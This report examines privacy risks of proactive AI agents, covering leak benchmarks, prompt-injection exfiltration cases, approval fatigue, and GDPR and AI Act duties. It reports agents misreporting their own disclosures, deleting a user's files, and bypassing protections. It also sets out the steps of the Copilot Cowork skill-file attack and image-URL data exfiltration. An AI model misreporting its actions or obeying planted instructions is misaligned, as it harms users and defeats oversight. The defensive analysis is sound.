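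On PrivacyLens, the benchmark in which agents write messages with access to private information, PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leakage from 33.06 to 8.32 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.08 to 7.30 per cent, while the agents could still do their tasks. The researchers then built a live version in which agents used real services such as Gmail. These are the leak rates for OpenAI's o3 model:

| Test | Told to be discreet | With PrivacyChecker |
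|---|---|---|
| Fixed cases, two tools | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Live, two tools | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Fixed cases, three tools | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Live, three tools | 28.6% | 16.7% |

In the live test, the checker removed nearly three-quarters of the leaks with two tools, but about two-fifths with three. A proactive agent that combines mail, calendar, files and news is closer to the three-tool case, where about one message in six still revealed something it shouldn't have.

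For the training, the researchers started with an instruction called CI-CoT, which tells a model to work out which details a task needs before it answers. They then used reinforcement learning, called CI-RL, which rewards a model for completing the task with suitable information and penalises improper disclosure. The tests used four small open models, and another model rated helpfulness on a scale with a maximum of 3:

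| Model | Leakage before | With CI-CoT | With CI-RL | Helpfulness before | With CI-CoT | With CI-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Microsoft's description of CI-RL as a way to keep the privacy gains of CI-CoT without making the model withhold too much fits Mistral well, but not the other three models. Both Qwen models had lost little or no helpfulness with the CI-CoT instruction alone, but they leaked much less with CI-RL. Neither method reduced Llama's leakage. All four models still leaked in at least 18 per cent of cases, which is too often for an agent that writes several messages a day.

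Newer tests suggest that the wording of the instruction matters. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested three defences on computer-using agents with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. In one, the agent first listed the recipient and the norms that apply to them. All three defences cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points in the tasks that the agents took on. The instruction-based defences reduced it to between 12.5 and 15.4 per cent and raised usefulness by 16 to 23 points, perhaps because an agent that knows whom it is writing to writes a better message. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), which uses longer conversations, a simple privacy instruction reduced average leakage to 5.12 per cent.

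These results are more encouraging than those of *CIMemories*, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

A stricter option is to keep unnecessary details away from the model that writes messages. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, in which one model selects the information a task requires and a second model, which sees only that selection, communicates with outsiders. In the joiner's case, the second model would receive only the customer's name and the new date, so it couldn't mention the operation. But the agent can make this selection only once it has a task, and it needs the joiner's whole calendar while it is still looking for a clash.

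No checker can fully settle which disclosures are proper. *Say Something Else* (2026) points out that people often disagree about what violates privacy, and concludes that fixed filtering rules are not enough. For example, one joiner would readily tell a regular customer about her hand, while another would tell nobody.

Checking an agent's messages also misses what its choices on a website reveal. If an agent clicks the option for premium subscribers, that choice reveals the user's subscription level to the site. *AgentTell* (2026) studied such leaks in agents that use a web browser. Facts such as a user's occupation or subscription level leaked most. The names of services where users had accounts leaked much less, because agents often took a neutral route, such as manual entry in 88.1 per cent of sessions involving a health provider. Agents can therefore often complete a task without revealing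 such information.

### Leaving the choice visible

Software could protect the joiner's own choice at the same stage by requiring every proposal to have separate fields for the facts, the agent's judgement and at least two alternatives, with a link to each source. An agent could then not submit only "Your meeting needs to move" as a proposal.

This takes some computing and a few seconds of reading. The form could also become a formality if the agent fills it with alternatives nobody would choose. An agent could use the full version only for decisions that affect other people or cost money, and handle a dentist's check-up in one line.

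### Why read-only access can still leak

Even an agent with read-only tools can send data out, as ShadowLeak showed. Willison (2026) described an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant. When a user asked it to summarise recent mail, an instruction planted in one message made it submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's online form. As with EchoLeak, the web address of an image carried the stolen text out. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

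Anthropic had tried to prevent such leaks by letting Claude open only web addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find its user's profile by following the links. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, one page at a time. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had opened, which prevented this kind of leak but limited Claude's ability to browse.

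Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, or a way to send data out. A proactive agent needs the first two to do its job, so only the third can be removed. The joiner's agent could fetch the day's trade news in one process that has no access to her data, then compare it with her files in another that has no internet access. It could not search for news about her particular supplier, because the search itself would reveal something about her business, so it would miss any story that only such a search would find.

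### Copilot Cowork and the user's own inbox

Approval rules depend on someone deciding correctly which actions are harmless. In May 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed how this can go wrong in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that works across a company's email and files. Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Cowork skipped this step when the recipient was the user.

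The exception looks sensible, because a message to oneself shouldn't reveal anything to anyone else. The attack turned it into a leak:

1. The user gives Cowork a skill file, a set of reusable instructions, that somebody has posted online. Five of its 81 lines are the attacker's.
2. The user asks for a review of the week's work.
3. Cowork collects download links for the user's files. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without logging in.
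4. It sends the user a message containing images whose web addresses include those links. Nobody has to approve this.
5. The user opens the message, the images load, and the attacker's website receives the links.

The attack worked in all five trials. It took more documents with Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model than the one Cowork sometimes chose by default, because Opus searched more thoroughly. A user who opened Cowork's record of the task could not see the contents of the message.

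PromptArmor warns that scheduled tasks make the problem worse, because they run repeatedly with nobody watching. An always-on agent that sends its user a morning brief depends on the same exception, because requiring approval for the brief would defeat its purpose. Blocking outside images in such messages would remedy this with little inconvenience. Administrators could also block file downloads, but then employees couldn't print those files or open them in Word.

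### Approval fatigue

Approval also depends on users paying attention. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. Axios reports that Meta's executives gave the same reason for not asking about every small action in Muse.

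The best remedy so far is for agents to ask permission less often. Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox, a restricted area where it could change files in the project folder but couldn't use the network by default. Mistakes inside the sandbox could do less damage, so the agent no longer had to ask before acting there, and permission requests fell by 84 per cent.

Such a sandbox is harder to build for the joiner. A programmer's agent can do much of its work on files that nobody else sees, but many of the useful things her agent does, such as paying or replying, affect other people. She could still let it draft, sort and calculate freely, and have it ask her only before it sends a message or spends money.

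Even careful people can approve the wrong action, because an agent that has been misled may repeat its misunderstanding in the approval request. People can also be tricked into giving the agent harmful instructions. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but contained a request to copy out secret login details. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier had nothing suspicious to catch, and only a limit on what the agent could reach or send would have stopped it.

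### Spending limits, undo and logs

Other safeguards are meant to reduce the harm from mistakes that get through. Willison recommends strict spending limits for any account whose credentials a coding agent can see. These limits reduce financial losses but don't protect against stolen information. With a limit of £200 a day, the joiner's agent could buy screws but couldn't send £4,180 to a thief. It also couldn't pay her timber supplier, so she would have to approve the large payments herself.

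Undo works best for actions within the user's own files. Summer Yue, a Meta employee, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios. Claude Cowork offers a folder setting that lets the agent read and write but not delete, which would prevent that kind of loss. An agent could also hold each outgoing message for an hour so that the user can stop it. This helps only if the user checks in time, and it is too slow when a customer wants a quote within the hour.

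Logs help people find out what happened, provided that the software around the agent writes them, not the agent itself. In *AgentTell*, agents leaked information about the user in 4,663 sessions, and in 34.5 per cent of these they told the user that they had disclosed nothing. Even an accurate log may not reveal an attack. Anthropic notes that when planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised action. A full log also creates another store of private information, and few people will read it every day.

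### How the safeguards compare

The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements, and assume each safeguard works as its designers intended. "Planted facts" include false claims like the thief's. "Lost choice" means the agent decides something before the user notices she could decide it herself.

| Safeguard | Over-collection | Wrong disclosure | Planted facts | Commercial steering | Lost choice | Main cost |
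|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer or narrower connectors | Helps a lot | Helps | Helps a little | Helps a little | No help | Missed links between sources |
| Processing on the device | Helps | No help | No help | No help | No help | A smaller model and a computer that stays on |
| Confidential VM | Helps | No help | No help | No help | No help | Faults are harder to investigate |
| Labels and separate models | No help | Helps | Helps a lot with actions, little with suggestions | Helps a little | No help | Blocks many legitimate tasks |
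| Disclosure check | No help | Helps a lot | No help | No help | No help | Extra computing, and some useful details withheld |
| Proposals with alternatives and sources | No help | No help | Helps a little | Helps | Helps | More to read |
| Approval before acting | No help | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps | The user's attention |
| Spending limits and undo | No help | Helps a little | Helps | Helps a little | Helps a little | Delays, and large payments by hand |
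| Logs written by the software | Reveals it later | Reveals it later | Reveals it later | Helps a little | Helps a little | Time to read them, and another private record |

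## What does the law require of these agents?

Companies can choose many of these safeguards, but they also have duties under data protection law, including some to people who never signed up. Suppose a friend emails the joiner that she starts chemotherapy on Monday. The next morning, the agent suggests sending flowers and offers to order them. The joiner is glad of the suggestion, but the company behind the agent has used health information about someone it has never dealt with.

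The main law here is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and the two are still similar.

### Who is responsible for the friend's data?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data only on a controller's behalf.

The joiner chose to connect her inbox, but Article 2 exempts purely personal or household activity, which clearly includes reading a friend's email and sending flowers. The EU's Court of Justice refused this exemption in *Lindqvist* (2003) to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues, including one woman's injured foot, on a public web page. The exemption also doesn't cover business, so if a customer had written to postpone a staircase because of chemotherapy, the joiner could be a controller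 herself.

The company cannot rely on the joiner's exemption, because the GDPR's introductory text says the regulation still applies to businesses that supply the means for personal activities. The company could argue that it is only a processor, like a firm that stores email. That is hard to argue if it trains models on what the agent reads or designs the agent to profile the user's contacts, since these are the company's own purposes. If the company were only a processor, the friend would also have no controller to turn to, because the joiner is exempt.

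*Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, states that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. The ICO doubts that ordinary people have the skills to govern an agent by themselves, so it expects more of the supplier. Who counts as the controller is still unsettled, and the ICO included the question in its call for evidence this autumn, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

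A user and the agent's provider can both be responsible when the exemption for personal or household use doesn't apply. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website shared responsibility with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A joiner who connects her business inbox to an agent might similarly share responsibility with its provider.

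### A legal basis for using the illness

The company needs a legal basis for using the friend's email. The joiner's consent and her contract with the company don't cover the friend. The most likely basis is legitimate interests, which requires the company to weigh its own and the joiner's interests against the friend's, including what the friend could reasonably expect. The company has a fair case for using an email about lunch on this basis.

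Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of health data unless one of a list of further conditions applies. Explicit consent would have to come from the friend, and she did not make her illness public by telling one person. The conditions for medical care and employment don't cover a suggestion to send her flowers. On a literal reading, the company meets none of the conditions.

That reading may be too broad, since it would also put spam filters and mailbox search at legal risk. A regulator could answer that a spam filter works the same way whatever the email is about, whereas the agent suggests flowers *because* the friend is ill. The Court of Justice also held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the ban, unless a condition applies.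 That ruling doesn't bind UK courts.

The ICO tells companies to assess whether an agent might infer or use such data, even when its purpose has nothing to do with health. If it might, they need either to have an Article 9 condition and tell people this could happen, or to restrict the agent technically. An agent that ignored other people's illnesses would be much easier to defend, but it would not remind the joiner about the flowers.

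### A purpose as broad as "help me"

Purpose limitation requires a company to have a clear purpose for the data it uses, and data minimisation requires it to use only the data necessary for that purpose. Both principles are hard to reconcile with an agent that reads a whole inbox in case something matters. The ICO warns companies against setting purposes broad enough to cover anything, and against giving an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Many of the people it consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may see for each purpose, while others argued that an agent with more context learns and performs better.

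A company could come closer to meeting these rules by breaking "help me" into narrower purposes, such as finding deadlines and remembering birthdays, and by discarding most of what the agent reads. Reading the friend's email once is easier to justify than storing the fact that the friend has cancer in case it becomes relevant later.

In the EU, Muse has separate controls for what it may read, whether Meta may train its models on conversations, and whether Muse may send an email or make a purchase, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). This separates the purposes sensibly, but only the person who signs up can set the controls, not her friend. Users may also misunderstand what they have allowed. *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes someone who inadvertently let Muse sell belongings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse sold them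 and arranged for the buyer to collect them from the user's home.

The friend also has the right to ask the company for a copy of her data, to have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, to have the data deleted. A company that gets someone's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, but the GDPR makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. The company would probably rely on that exception, and writing to everyone who has ever emailed a user would do little for anyone's privacy. But if nobody tells the friend that the company has her data, she won't know to use her rights. The ICO calls this kind of data use "invisible processing".

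Even if the friend asks about her data, Meta has to work out which "Anna" in the joiner's agent is her, and its answer might reveal what the joiner has told the agent in confidence. A Confidential VM would make it even harder to answer her, because if Meta cannot look inside the joiner's machine, it cannot search it for the friend's data. The technology that best protects the joiner from Meta therefore also weakens the friend's rights against Meta.

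### Rules about influence

Other laws are concerned with what the suggestion does to the joiner. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems. A system breaks the ban only if all of these conditions hold:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The company need not intend this, since the effect is enough.
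- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

Consumer law has a lower threshold, because nobody has to prove significant harm. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a business can break the law by misleading people or hiding important information if this is likely to change what an average consumer buys. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover without going to court. It published guidance for businesses that use AI agents on 9 March 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses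 on agentic AI* (2026). But these laws concern dealings between businesses and consumers, so they barely apply to an agent that rearranges someone's diary.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A suggestion normally falls outside this rule because the user decides, unless the user merely goes along with it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself where a lender relied heavily on it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some of these restrictions, as Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* notes, but people can still contest a significant automated decision and ask for a human to step in.

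No court has applied these rules to the following examples, so the answers are judgements:

| Suggestion | AI Act's manipulation ban | Consumer law | Automated-decision rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send flowers to a sick friend | No | No | No |
| The same, from a florist that secretly pays the agent's maker | Unlikely, because the harm is small | Possibly, because the payment is hidden | No |
| "Your meeting with the architect needs to move" | Unlikely | No, because she isn't buying anything | No |
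| A ruinous loan, recommended deceptively when the user is tired | Possibly | Probably | Unlikely, because the user decides |
| "A conversation about reliability" with the apprentice | No | No | Possibly, if the joiner disciplines staff on the agent's word |

Most suggestions fall below the law's thresholds because they are small, mostly true and easy to refuse. The thresholds are there for a good reason, since without them the law would apply to any shop assistant who recommended a more expensive drill. But they are better suited to a single serious decision than to effects that build up gradually. An agent that picks eight of the joiner's twelve problems every week may change how she runs her business, although no single suggestion does her significant harm.

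### What regulators have said and done

British regulators have commented on personal agents repeatedly this year. The ICO cautioned that its January report was neither guidance nor a set of formal expectations (Inside Privacy, *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*). Its tone was firmer by October, when its technology director, Richard Nevinson, said in an announcement that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

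Ten large developers had changed their data practices or promised to. The regulator had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and accessed outside systems. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, stresses that these were enquiries and that nobody had been found in breach. The call for evidence, which closed on 20 November, will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

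The ICO also works with the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator, Ofcom, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of companies that sell these agents. They complained that companies' contact with regulators "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

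Muse launched in the UK eight days later, so British users already had it when dots arrived in December. In the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, said the regulator had told Meta before the launch that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public includes the joiner's friend. Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. This gives the regulator an early view of problems, but it is weaker than an order, and the statement didn't approve the product.

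*UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the CMA and the FCA published statements the same day. Muse connects to financial accounts, which would explain the FCA's interest.

Muse became available in the EU on 7 December. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) usually leads on complaints about Meta, whose European headquarters are in Dublin. In a statement on Meta AI, the DPC (2025) said its talks with technology companies had led several to add safeguards before launching in the EU. The statement was about training language models, which raises different questions from running an agent that reads an inbox.

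In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. If a company promised not to use an agent's data for advertising and then did, either could treat that as deception. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children, how the companies make money from people's engagement, and how they use what people tell the chatbots. The questions about money and data would also apply to proactive agents.

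### Enforce the old duties, or add loyalty?

Neely thinks existing law already covers most of the harms from agents, and that companies should name someone responsible for each agent now instead of waiting for new rules. The friend's case supports this view on data. The GDPR already protects her so strictly that, read literally, it may forbid the suggestion, and another law would add little. Neely concedes it is still unclear whether the existing rules work well enough in practice. The ICO has told the government that some current training methods are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law.

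Good rules also achieve little if nobody enforces them. Eko's *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta* describes a Norwegian who complained about Meta in 2024. In April 2026, the regulator asked the complainant to consider dropping the matter so that it could record an amicable settlement. Eko is a campaign group giving one side of a single case, but two years would be a long wait for someone who wants an agent to delete information about their illness.

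Others want the law to add a duty of loyalty to the user. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) proposes one for agents that serve consumers, particularly in finance and healthcare. It argues that companies do not currently have to disclose conflicts of interest, so people may suffer harm they cannot see. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* starts from the law of agency, which covers people who represent others, such as estate agents and lawyers.

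The AI AGENT Act, a bill drafted by the Democratic US senator Mark Warner, would require agents with access to email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to a summary by the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The bill would also help start-ups' agents compete with those of the largest technology companies. Competition matters because agents could let platforms control what people do as well as what they see, while truly independent agents could help people resist the platforms, as Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*.

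A duty of loyalty would help most where current law is weakest. If Muse recommended a new sawdust extractor when a £15 filter would do, every statement in the proposal might be true, and the joiner might have no complaint under consumer law. Under a duty of loyalty, she could object that Meta's fee had influenced the advice. This would still be hard to prove, because she would need to know what the agent had considered and left out. The duty also wouldn't settle who is liable when one company builds the agent and another supplies the model. Rossini (2026) sees important gaps in liability, especially for model developers, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*

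Loyalty to the joiner would not protect her friend either. A loyal agent might read the friend's emails more closely and keep information about the illness for longer, because that would help it serve the joiner. The friend would still depend on data protection law and on a regulator willing to enforce it for someone who may not know that the agent exists.
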